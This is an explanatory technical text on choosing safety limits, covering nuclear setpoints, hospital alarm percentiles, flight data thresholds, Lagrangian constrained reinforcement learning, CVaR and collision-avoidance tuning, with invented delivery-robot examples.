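Estimating drift between tests can be difficult. In an NRC example, a manufacturer expects an instrument to drift by 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the instrument always drifts in the same direction, the total is 4 × 0.25%, or 1%. If the drift in each period is random and independent, the root sum of squares gives only 0.5%.

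Assuming more drift is safer when an engineer places the setpoint, because it leaves a larger back-off, but assuming less is safer when the engineer judges an as-found reading, because a wide tolerance could hide a failing instrument.

Testing can also reveal clerical mistakes. When US plants introduced formal programs for evaluating setpoints, they found that some settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations. An AI developer can make the same mistake by calculating a limit of 0.35 m and shipping a configuration file with an older value.

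### Applying the calculation to AI systems

A setpoint calculation requires a known harm boundary and a way to measure the distance to it. Distances, speeds and budgets often meet this requirement. Suppose a purchasing agent must not spend more than $250 a day, but its running total can omit up to $30 of recent purchases and up to $10 of tax. These omissions aren't random and can easily occur together, so the operator should add them and stop the agent when its running total reaches $210. The calculation doesn't apply to a rule such as "check the booking date before canceling", because there is no distance to a boundary to measure.

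The assumption that errors are independent is riskier for AI systems. Wet pavement lengthens the robot's braking distance, and reflections from the same pavement may make the software misjudge how far away people are. In that case, the operator should add the two allowances, which gives the 0.39 m limit. A vision model may also make the same mistake every time in a certain kind of scene, such as one with a person in dark clothing at dusk. A test set with few such scenes would give an allowance that is too small for them, however many readings it contained.

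A software update can change the vision model's errors, so the operator should measure them again for each new version, even if the hardware is the same.

A reactor can't learn where its setpoint is, but a retrained robot can bunch just outside its limit. Those passes leave little room for error, so the operator should check the new log for an increase in trips that reach the limit. (Some training algorithms learn the back-off from experience instead of using a fixed calculation.)

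The standard allows less rigorous methods for settings that matter less to safety, but the NRC has not taken a position on which methods are suitable.

### Hospital alarms set by percentile

When nobody can calculate where harm begins, people often set the limit at a **percentile**, the value below which a given percentage of past readings fall. Hospitals have tried this for monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's heart or breathing rate leaves a set range.

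In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that individual hospitals had tens of thousands of alarms a day and that 85–99% were false or required no action. Staff exposed to so many alarms can stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. For children, the ranges used to set alarm limits came from expert opinion or small samples of healthy children, so they poorly fit patients who were ill but recovering normally.

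In *Safety Analysis of Proposed Data-Driven Physiologic Alarm Parameters for Hospitalized Children*, Goel, Poole and colleagues (2016) derived new ranges from patients at a children's hospital at Stanford. They used 62,508 measurements from 7,202 children on general wards, excluding any child who had been in intensive care. They took no more than ten pairs of heart and breathing rates from each child so that long stays wouldn't dominate the results. They divided the children into 14 age groups and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of each group.

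The researchers tested the limits on a later group of 2,287 children. Out-of-range readings fell from 43,285 under the hospital's existing ranges to 19,240, a 55.6% reduction. The reduction was 45% for heart rates and 61% for breathing rates.

To see whether the wider limits would miss emergencies, they examined 148 cases from one year. In 128 of these, staff had called a rapid response team, and in the other 20, the patient had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Under the old limits, 144 of the 148 patients had at least one abnormal heart or breathing rate in the previous 12 hours, compared with 138 under the new limits. Eight patients no longer had a reading that counted as abnormal, while two others now had a heart rate that counted as low.

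All eight had breathing rates that were high by the old standard but normal by the new one. According to their records, staff had acted on other signs, such as low oxygen, vomiting blood or an abnormal laboratory result. One was an 18-year-old in anaphylactic shock. Goel and colleagues concluded that the new limits were at least as safe as the old ones.

The 138 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because many children without an emergency would also have had an abnormal reading. By design, about 10% of heart rates and 10% of breathing rates fall outside the new limits. If a child had three pairs of readings in 12 hours and all six were independent, the chance that at least one was out of range would be 47%. The true figure is probably lower, because readings from the same child tend to be similar. The study didn't report how often children had an out-of-range reading in the 12 hours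 before an uneventful period, so it can't show how well the limits separated children in danger from the rest.

In *Physiologic Monitor Alarms for Children*, an editorial on the study, Bonafide, Brady and Daymont pointed out that the readings came from nurses' charts, but the alarms would come from monitors. Nurses tend to record more stable values and may ignore a brief change, so a monitor with the same limits would probably sound more often than the charts suggested. They also argued that reviewing old charts can hardly ever prove that new alarm limits are safe, and recommended that hospitals pilot the limits before adopting them widely.

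### Why the hospital rejected wider limits

Goel and colleagues considered using the 1st and 99th percentiles, which would have reduced alarms further. The hospital's medical and patient safety committees decided against it. In many age groups, the 99th percentile was higher than the rate at which doctors would already be concerned.

This shows the main weakness of a percentile. The readings came from children in the hospital, some quite ill, so a heart rate could be fairly common among them and still be a reason to check on the patient. The committees could see this only by comparing the percentiles with medical knowledge that wasn't in the data.

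In their editorial, Bonafide and colleagues suggested that hospitals instead consider setting the upper limit for heart and breathing rates at the 99th percentile or higher, and the lower limit at the 5th or 10th. They pointed out that a very slow rate is more immediately dangerous than an equally rare fast one, and that a fast rate alone rarely requires immediate action. They and the committees disagreed about how dangerous a fast rate is, and a larger sample of ordinary readings wouldn't settle that.

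*Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* (2017) describes a later project in which staff tried limits of this kind on real monitors, in a 20-bed ward that mainly treated children with heart conditions. They used percentiles to set the heart rate limits but adjusted the breathing limits over several rounds.

| Median alarms per monitored bed per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
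| All heart and breathing monitor alarms | 52 | 41 | −21% |
| Heart rate | 9 | 7.5 | −17% |
| Breathing rate | 16.8 | 8.0 | −53% |

The overall reduction was much smaller than 55.6%, partly because about half of the alarms had causes other than the two rates. After the change, the ward had 57 rapid response calls, 8 respiratory emergencies and no cardiac arrests. Whenever a patient's rates were outside the old limits at the time of one of these events, they were also outside the new limits.

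That is reassuring, but by the rule of three, 65 events cannot rule out the new limits missing up to about 5% of the emergencies the old ones would have caught. The project also compared the ward with its own past, so other changes could explain some of the drop in alarms.

### Graded levels in flight data

Airlines search recorded flight data for signs of danger, using thresholds to determine which flights an analyst examines. Because this happens after the flight, an airline can set several thresholds for the same measurement without affecting how the aircraft flies.

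*Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022), from EOFDM, a European forum of airlines, regulators, researchers and software companies, describes several ways to choose thresholds. Some thresholds are based on physical limits. For example, an Airbus A320 needs maintenance after a landing that reaches 2.6 g (2.6 times the force of gravity). An airline that wants to prevent hard landings should also set thresholds below 2.6 g, so it can see whether landings are getting harder before one causes damage.

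Other thresholds come from operating procedures. Where a procedure requires an aircraft to be ready to land by 1,000 feet above the airfield, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) suggests recording separate events when it still isn't ready at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) gives the example of an airline that tracks how often aircraft bank by more than 45 degrees, but investigates more closely or contacts the crew when the angle reaches 60 degrees.

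For measurements with no physical limit or procedure, such as sideways acceleration in turbulence, EOFDM suggests plotting the distribution and choosing a value that only a small share of flights, perhaps 0.1%, exceeds. The airline should consider what it will do about those flights before settling on a value.

EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) offers a four-level scale, which would suit the robot as well:

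| Level | Meaning | Flight example | Robot equivalent (invented data) | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Departure from procedure or accepted practice | Brief, small excess in descent speed | 0.50 m to under 0.80 m | 367 |
| 1 | The aircraft approached or exceeded at least one main safeguard | "Sink rate" warning | 0.35 m to under 0.50 m | 24 |
| 2 | Only the final safety barrier remained | "Pull up" warning | Under 0.35 m, without contact | 9 |
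| 3 | The unwanted outcome occurred | Near collision with the ground | Contact | 0 |

Airlines follow trends at level 0, plan how to reduce events at level 1, look for the root cause of each level 2 event and fully investigate anything at level 3. A robot fleet making a million trips a year would have about 900 level 2 events, or two or three a day, which a small team could review. It would also have about 36,700 level 0 events, too many to review individually but enough to show a trend clearly.

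A high severity level doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. EOFDM assigns the level automatically from the recorded numbers, but an analyst has to judge the risk from the circumstances, such as the robot's speed.

### When there are too many events or too few

Airlines adjust these thresholds as they gain experience. Too many events may mean that the threshold is unsuitable or the data is bad. Airlines can require the condition to last for a minimum time, so that a momentary error doesn't count. The robot's operator could similarly ignore a clearance that appears in only one reading in the shadow log. For a limit that stops the robot, though, waiting for another reading would increase the stopping distance.

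If most of the unwanted events come from one place, the UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends changing the rule only for that place, so that the event is still detected everywhere else. It gives the example of an airfield whose departure procedure keeps triggering events. But it also warns that the procedure may need another look, since it isn't safe just because pilots were following it. A robot operator whose events all came from one narrow sidewalk would have to consider whether the robot should use that sidewalk at all.

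Having too few events is harder to notice, because a threshold that misses danger produces a clean record. EOFDM suggests checking whether the system detects the incidents that airlines must report by law. It also recommends testing a new event definition in stages. The airline first tests it on flights where it already knows something went wrong, then on a week or month of ordinary flights to count the false alarms, and then on more flights and aircraft types. To confirm that the detector works, the airline can also temporarily set the threshold so that normal flights trigger it, then restore the intended value.

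The airline should log each adjustment and the reason for it, as with any change to a limit or detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2025) makes European guidance on flight data monitoring more specific by introducing a minimum set of risks to monitor and conditions for validating events. It takes effect two years after publication.

### When the usual distance isn't safe

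Suppose the robot's operator adopts the 0.1% figure and sets the limit at the distance that only 10 trips in 10,000 came within. On the curve fitted to the log, that distance is about 0.36 m, which is almost exactly the limit from the setpoint calculation, but the two stop matching as soon as the robot's behavior changes.

| Robot (invented data) | Limit set at 0.1% of trips | Limit from the setpoint calculation | Trips on which the calculated limit acts |
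|---|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 0.36 m | 0.35 m | 9 |
| Passes everyone 0.10 m closer | 0.26 m | 0.35 m | About 22 |
| Passes everyone 0.20 m farther away | 0.56 m | 0.35 m | About 2 |

The percentile limit acts on 10 trips in every case because the operator set it to. It leaves the robot that passes closer only 1 cm beyond the stopping distance to cover errors, so that robot would stop too late more than 40% of the time. With the robot that stays farther away, the limit would interrupt passes that were never close to dangerous.

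A percentile keeps the intervention rate steady and lets the amount of protection vary, while a setpoint calculation does the reverse. A limit set by percentile alone therefore builds in whatever the system already does wrong, and resetting it from each new log would loosen it whenever the robot operated less safely. Near Reagan National, for example, a percentile would have classed many of the loose encounters between helicopters and airplanes as ordinary traffic.

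Percentiles are still useful for finding episodes that deserve a closer look, especially when nobody knows where harm begins, and for showing how much work a proposed limit would create. But someone who understands the harm has to check the limit, as the hospital's committees did.

For the robot, the operator should calculate the limit first and then use the log to see how often it would trigger. If it would trigger too often, moving it to a more convenient percentile would only remove protection. The operator could instead shorten the distance the robot needs by slowing it near people. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot would stop in about 0.08 m and a quarter of a second, during which a person walking toward it would cover 0.35 m. With the same 0.10 m for errors, a limit of about 0.53 m would protect that person, compared with 0.98 m at the higher speed. The shorter limit would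 have triggered on about 40 trips in the log instead of more than 400, but the robot would move at half the speed whenever people were nearby.

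## Weighing a tighter limit against task performance

Slowing the robot near people would let its operator use a shorter limit, but the robot would also make fewer deliveries. To choose between options like these, the operator needs to know how much each one would reduce the robot's work. Researchers express this reduction as the task performance lost per unit of tightening. They can get this rate from the limit's Lagrange multiplier or measure it by training the system at several limits.

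### The multiplier as a price

A **Markov decision process** describes a task as a set of situations, the actions available in each, the reward for each step, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. A **constrained Markov decision process** adds a cost for each step and a limit *d* on the expected total cost. It formalizes the training budgets described earlier. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes expected reward *J*(π) while keeping expected cost *J*_c(π) at or below *d*. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman proved that when there are finitely many situations and actions, some best policy depends only on the current situation, though it may have to choose between actions at random.

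Suppose the robot can take a busy route, with 20 deliveries and 1.0 close passes an hour, or a quiet route, with 18 deliveries and 0.2 close passes an hour (these figures are invented). The limit is an average of 0.6 close passes an hour. Always taking the busy route would break the limit, but using only the quiet route would leave part of it unused. Under the best policy, the robot spends half its time on each route and averages 19 deliveries and 0.6 close passes an hour.

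To find such a policy, researchers replace the limit with a charge for each unit of cost. The result is called the **Lagrangian**, and the charge λ, which can't be negative, is the multiplier:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*J*_c(π) − *d*)

If λ is 2.5, each close pass subtracts 2.5 deliveries from the robot's score. The busy route then scores 20 − 2.5 × 1.0 = 17.5, and the quiet route scores 18 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 17.5. The robot would always take the busy route if the penalty were smaller and the quiet route if it were larger. The routes are equally good only at 2.5, so the half-and-half policy is also optimal at that value.

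The same reasoning works in general. Let *P*(*d*) be the best performance possible within the limit, and let *g*(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches. Then *g*(λ) is never lower than *P*(*d*), because a policy within the limit has a cost of at most *d*, so the λ term can only add to its score. The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the one that makes *g* as low as possible. If at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, *g*(λ*) equals *P*(*d*). This result is called strong duality, and Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, prove it even for limits that the agent has to estimate. For the best policy π*, it follows that:

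*P*(*d*) = *g*(λ*) ≥ *J*(π*) + λ*(*d* − *J*_c(π*)) ≥ *J*(π*) = *P*(*d*)

Since both ends are the same, everything between them must be equal too, which leaves:

λ*(*d* − *J*_c(π*)) = 0

Under **complementary slackness**, either the best policy uses its whole allowance or the multiplier is zero. If the operator raised the limit to 1.3 close passes an hour, the robot would take the busy route every time and leave 0.3 of those passes unused. The multiplier would then be zero, and removing the limit would change nothing.

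A positive multiplier λ is the limit's shadow price. Loosening the limit by a small amount δ adds λ*δ to every policy's Lagrangian, so the best performance can rise by at most λ*δ. In the example, raising the limit from 0.6 to 0.7 would let the robot spend 62.5% of its time on the busy route and make 19.25 deliveries an hour. That is 0.25 more deliveries for 0.1 more close passes, or 2.5 deliveries per close pass, which equals the multiplier.

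### A sweep for the delivery robot

The operator can also directly measure how much performance is lost to a tighter limit, by retraining the robot at several limits and counting deliveries. This works for a minimum distance, which has no single multiplier because it applies at every moment.

| Minimum distance (invented data) | Deliveries per hour | Deliveries lost per extra 10 cm since the previous setting |
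|---|---|---|
| Under 0.35 m | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.35 m | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 m | 18.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.20 m | 14.5 | 1.0 |

Each extra 10 cm of required distance reduces task performance more than the last because it affects more trips. In the shadow log, 33 of 10,000 trips came within 0.50 m of a person, but 400 came within 0.80 m. A robot with a 1.20 m limit would also have to wait or turn back on many sidewalks where it could otherwise pass.

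A limit can affect the robot's behavior even when the measured loss in performance is zero. A 0.35 m limit would stop the robot on 9 trips in 10,000. If each stop took a minute, the robot would lose 9 minutes in 500 hours of work, or about 0.006 deliveries an hour, which becomes zero when the operator rounds to one decimal place. The limit is worth keeping because this loss is so small and the stops might prevent a collision.

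The sweep can also help the operator choose between two equally protective combinations of speed and distance limit. To avoid hitting someone who walks toward it, the robot needs a limit of 0.98 m if it slows to 1 m/s near people, or 0.53 m if it slows to 0.5 m/s. If output changes evenly between the tested settings, the robot would make about 16.7 deliveries an hour with the longer limit and about 19.6 with the shorter one. The lower speed is therefore the better choice unless the extra slowing itself reduces output by more than 2.9 deliveries an hour.

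Small losses in output are hard to measure because retraining gives slightly different results each time. If output varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 deliveries an hour, the difference in mean output between the 0.35 m and 0.50 m settings would have a standard error of 0.22 with ten runs at each. The measured loss of 0.3 could then easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error would take 40 runs at each setting.

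### Prices measured in benchmarks

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger sweep on eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. On each task, they fixed the multiplier at 25 values from 0.1 to 10, trained ten agents at each value, and plotted return (the total reward in an episode) against cost. The slope of the curve measures how much return is lost as the limit is tightened.

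On a task called PointButton, tightening the limit reduced performance at a roughly constant rate. On Hopper, the rate was high for limits below about 25, lower between about 25 and 300, and high again above that.

Hopper's pattern shouldn't occur if training always finds the best policy. An agent could follow a policy that meets a tight limit in some episodes and one that needs a looser limit in the rest. On average, it would meet an intermediate limit and get a proportionate share of the extra return. With perfect training, the return gained per unit of loosening could therefore only fall or stay the same as the limit loosened. A later rise suggests that training missed some better policies or that the curve is noisy.

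The researchers also trained agents at specific cost limits, using a multiplier that adjusted automatically. The table below shows the results for four navigation tasks. The last column divides the gain in return by the increase in actual cost.

| Task | Return at a limit of 10 (actual cost) | Return at a limit of 25 (actual cost) | Return gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) | About 0 |
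| PointGoal | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.8 (25.5) | 1.0 |
| PointButton | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.6 (26.7) | 0.3 |
| PointPush | 0.6 (8.9) | 4.4 (25.4) | 0.2 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 made no clear difference to the return on PointCircle but reduced it by 71% on PointGoal. The same limit can therefore be loose on one task and severe on another. The figures in the last column aren't comparable between tasks, because each task has its own reward scale.

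On three of the four tasks, the agents slightly exceeded the limit of 25 on average. Individual runs varied a lot, so an agent could exceed its limit even when its method's average did not. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which would apply a back-off to a budget.

Another reason to leave a back-off is that agents consistently underestimate their future costs during training, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. When an agent is over its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose estimate is too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate will be 8 three times out of four, so it averages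 9. Gao and colleagues measured the bias by running 1,000 episodes and comparing the real costs with the estimates. A developer should likewise measure the final cost from complete episodes.

### Where the cost limits come from

The limit of 25 in these experiments is mostly a convention. It appears in the example code of *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Spoor and colleagues say that researchers often choose limits arbitrarily, without checking how restrictive they are. They recommend testing each task at two or more limits, including one where tightening the limit greatly reduces task performance and one where it has little effect. For example, they suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal, and 50 and 150 for PointButton. Even within a single task, the choice of limit affected which algorithm looked best.

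Another approach is to fix how much performance a developer will give up. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and capped the multiplier at the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the penalty-free return. For the delivery robot, a 75% rule would require at least 15 deliveries an hour, which would allow the 0.80 m limit but not the 1.20 m one. This makes the loss predictable, but 75% is also a convention, and the rule doesn't account for how much harm each setting prevents.

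The performance lost to a tighter limit also depends on how well the developer can train the system. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents that earned more reward than a human baseline at a lower average safety cost in several settings of the HASARD benchmark. A developer who had measured the trade-off with weaker agents would have overestimated how much safety reduces performance. If a sweep shows a large loss, it may be worth improving the training before loosening the limit.

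### Averages that hide bad episodes

A limit on expected cost applies to the average across episodes, so some episodes can go far over it. Suppose the operator defines the cost of a trip as how far the robot came inside 0.80 m, so a pass at 0.68 m has a cost of 0.12 m and contact has a cost of 0.80 m. The three robots below each made 10,000 trips.

| Robot (invented data) | Average cost per trip | Average cost of the worst 100 trips |
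|---|---|---|
| Passes 400 people at 0.68 m | 0.0048 m | 0.12 m |
| As in the log | 0.0048 m | 0.29 m |
| Touches 60 people and gives everyone else at least 0.80 m | 0.0048 m | 0.48 m |

These robots look equally safe under a limit on the average cost, even though one of them hit 60 people. The last column gives the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of episodes, set here at 1%. If the operator capped CVaR at 0.30 m, the robot that hit people would fail and the other two would pass.

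A simpler option is to cap the 99th percentile of cost, the value that only 1% of trips exceed, but this cap can miss rare contacts. The robot that touches people does so on only 0.6% of its trips, so its 99th percentile is zero. CVaR counts those trips because it includes everything beyond the percentile.

*Saute RL* (2022) compares these approaches on CarGoal, a simulated driving task:

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
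|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Limit on average cost (PID-Lagrangian) | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on average cost reduced the average by 31%, but the 99th percentile rose. The CVaR limit nearly eliminated cost in ordinary episodes and reduced it in the worst ones, but reward was about 8% lower than with no limit. Sauté, the researchers' own method, matched the CVaR limit on the 90th percentile and did better on the other three measures. It shows the agent its remaining safety budget, so the agent can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. The figures come from training and the rewards varied considerably, so the small differences in reward may be due to chance.

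The main drawback of a tail limit is that it relies on few episodes. The worst 1% of the robot's log is 100 trips, and the worst 0.1% is only 10. A developer who wants to control very rare events this way needs far more data, or a simulator that produces such events realistically.

Researchers have also tried giving each situation its own multiplier, so the penalty for risk can be high at a crowded crossing and zero on an empty path. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can make training less stable. A neural network estimates the multipliers, and a change to the multiplier for one situation spreads to others. This amplifies the swings that already occur when a policy and its multiplier adjust to each other.

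### Loosening a limit until the gain equals a stated cost

In a sweep, someone has to look at the results and pick a setting. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, make that choice part of training. The developer starts with an ideal limit and states what it costs to relax it by each amount. Training then relaxes the limit until the performance gained from a little more relaxation equals the stated cost of that relaxation. Writing *u* for the amount of relaxation and *h*(*u*) for its cost, the balance is:

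rate at which *h* increases with *u* = λ*(*u*)

The right-hand side is the limit's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier, after the limit is relaxed by *u*. Training already estimates this multiplier, so the method needs no separate sweep.

Suppose the robot's operator prefers a 1.20 m limit but is willing to relax it if deliveries increase enough. The simplest rule is to require a fixed gain for each 10 cm of relaxation, such as 0.5 deliveries an hour. Relaxing the limit from 1.20 m to 0.80 m gains 1.0 delivery an hour for each 10 cm, which is more than required. Going below 0.80 m gains only 0.4 for each 10 cm, so the operator sets the limit at 0.80 m. Hounie and colleagues show that requiring a fixed gain like this is equivalent to the common practice of adding a fixed penalty to the training objective.

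They mostly use a cost that grows with the square of the relaxation, so each step costs more than the last. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the same idea and writes the cost as β*u*²/2, which gives a simple rule:

*u* = λ/β

If β is 0.4 and *u* counts steps of 10 cm, the robot's limit would relax by 1.0 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 steps, to 0.95 m. It would relax to 0.80 m with β at 0.2 and to 0.50 m with β at 0.05. The operator now chooses β instead of the limit itself, but that choice has just as much influence.

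Hounie and colleagues tested the method on federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The original limit required the model's error for each client to be close to the average. The method relaxed this limit most for clients whose unusual data made it difficult to meet. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with the same rank. Relaxation improved accuracy at 77–94% of the ranks, but the largest gain was 4.8 percentage points, while the largest loss was 23.3 points.

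That pattern could be dangerous for a safety limit. If the operator set a separate limit for each neighborhood, the method would relax it most where keeping a distance from people reduces deliveries the most, probably on the most crowded streets. An operator can prevent this by making the penalty for relaxing the limit effectively infinite below some distance, such as the 0.35 m that the setpoint calculation requires for a slow robot and a standing person.

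The method is more attractive when nobody knows what the limit should be. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to recognize handwritten digits and required it to cope with rotated, shifted and resized images. When the digits in the dataset were shifted, the model trained with the full requirements was 93.7% accurate, compared with 94.6% for a model with no requirements. Relaxing the requirements raised accuracy to 95.2%. Some of the requirements didn't suit the data, and a sign of this was that meeting them greatly reduced performance.

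*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to agents whose limits aren't settled before training. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies it to language models, setting a separate requirement for each training example and relaxing the requirements most where they are hardest to meet.

### Collision alerts in aircraft

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Its designers wrote the rules by hand. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that an update with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009, the FAA began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X, which calculates when to alert by weighing a penalty for a near collision against a penalty for an alert.

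Unnecessary alerts are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in US recordings occurred during normal operations. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, TCAS issues alerts so frequently that pilots often switch off its instructions to climb or descend (Smith, 2013, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*). A more sensitive system could therefore protect fewer flights.

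*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million situations, each combining the aircraft's positions and speeds. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an alert, and an extra one to reversing an earlier instruction or demanding a faster climb. A computer works backward one step at a time from the moment of a possible collision, finding the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. This takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table that the aircraft looks up once a second.

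Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01 (invented figures). The system should then alert whenever an alert reduces the chance of a near collision by more than 1 percentage point. In a simplified version of the model, the best action with less than five seconds left is not to alert. TCAS assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond, so an alert that late would add a penalty and probably have no benefit.

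In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets the limit, and the penalty needed to meet it is found during training. The designers of ACAS X instead set the penalties first, simulated the result, and changed the penalties if there were too many near collisions or alerts.

The designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, couldn't tune it on actual collisions because there were too few. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one in every 100 million flight hours. The designers instead counted near collisions, defined as separations under 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, in millions of simulated encounters generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To estimate how often the system would alert in normal traffic, they replayed more than 100,000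 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports.

The tuning took nine rounds over fifteen months. In the first three, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight the most. The designers raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the instructed one. ACAS X then replaced many of the climb and descend instructions with milder ones, such as leveling off.

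With TCAS, the simulated aircraft had 3.60% as many near collisions as they would have had with no system. The final version of ACAS X lowered that to 1.48%, which is 59% fewer than with TCAS. Near collisions caused by the system itself fell by half, disruptive alerts fell by 28%, and total alerts fell by 50% (59% in the paper's abstract).

ACAS X produced both fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS, so TCAS had not achieved the best available trade-off. An operator who adjusted only the TCAS rules would have concluded that fewer near collisions required more alerts. The results depend on the simulations, including standard assumptions about how pilots respond, and Holland and colleagues published them before a flight test had taken place.

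In addition to using penalties, the designers required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, so a large reduction in alerts could not make up for extra near collisions.

### What a shadow price can't say

A common and correct objection is that a shadow price measures lost work and doesn't measure how much a harm matters. Suppose demand for the delivery robot falls to 12 deliveries an hour. The robot can make 14.5 even with a 1.20 m limit, so it could adopt the widest distance in the sweep without losing an order. The shadow price of every setting in the table would drop to zero, although being hit by the robot would be just as bad as before.

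A tighter limit would also mean more lost deliveries for a badly trained robot that has trouble finding its way around people. If the limit were set by the number of deliveries lost, the case for allowing close passes would be strongest for the least capable robot. The operator gains from the extra deliveries under a looser limit, while pedestrians bear most of the added risk.

The operator can still estimate how many deliveries a tighter limit would lose for each contact it prevents. At 20 deliveries an hour, a million trips take 50,000 hours. Moving the limit from 0.35 m to 0.50 m would lose 0.3 deliveries an hour, or 15,000 in that time. On the earlier estimates, the robot would touch about 50 people in a million trips without a limit, and the 0.35 m limit would prevent 95% of those contacts. The 0.50 m limit could prevent at most the remaining 2.5, so the operator would lose at least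 6,000 deliveries for each additional contact prevented.

That figure is very uncertain because the estimated contact rate without a limit ranged from roughly 3 to 200 in a million. If the 0.35 m limit still prevents 95% of contacts, the minimum could be from 1,500 to 100,000 deliveries per contact. Delivery data can't determine whether 6,000 is too many, because that depends on how badly a contact would hurt someone and what risk the people on the sidewalk should have to accept.

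The operator can still use such figures to compare safety measures without deciding what avoiding a contact is worth. Suppose that driving more slowly past a school would mean 500 fewer deliveries for each contact avoided, and that the injuries prevented would be at least as serious as those the wider limit prevents. An operator willing to give up 6,000 deliveries per contact avoided by the wider limit should slow down at the school first.

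## Adjusting limits automatically from incoming data

A fixed limit can become outdated as crowds, routes and software change, so some algorithms adjust safety settings as new data comes in. They can change either the penalty that keeps a system within a fixed limit or the limit itself.

Suppose the robot's training budget allows 40 close passes per 1,000 trips. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty is meant to keep the robot within that limit, whereas one that adjusts the limit itself may raise it to 50, so a mistaken adjustment can change what counts as safe.

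### Adjusting the penalty

The penalty is the limit's multiplier λ, the charge for each unit of cost during training. The plain method updates it after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + *K*_I × (measured cost − limit)

If the result is negative, λ becomes zero. The constant *K*_I sets how fast the penalty changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers would call this integral control, because the penalty depends on the total excess so far. Integral control tends to overshoot, as in this invented example with *K*_I at 0.1:

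| Training round | Close passes per 1,000 trips | Excess over the limit of 40 | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 34 | −6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 32 | −8 | 2.6 |

The penalty is highest when the robot first meets the limit, so it pushes the number of close passes well below 40. The penalty then falls for as long as the number stays below 40. By the time close passes climb back to 40, the penalty may be too low to stop them from going higher, and the cycle repeats.

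A larger *K*_I makes the swings smaller and shorter. But when Stooke and colleagues tested high values on a simulated four-legged robot, they also reduced the robot's reward, because the penalty reacted to random variation in the measured cost and jumped between extremes.

They instead used **PID control**, a standard engineering method named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

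λ = *K*_P × (current excess) + *K*_I × (total excess so far) + *K*_D × (rise in cost since the last round)

The proportional term reacts immediately. With *K*_P at 0.1, it would add 2.0 to the penalty in round 1, add nothing in round 4, and subtract 0.6 in round 5. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising, so it can raise the penalty before the robot reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed because without it the penalty would drop to zero whenever the robot exactly met the limit.

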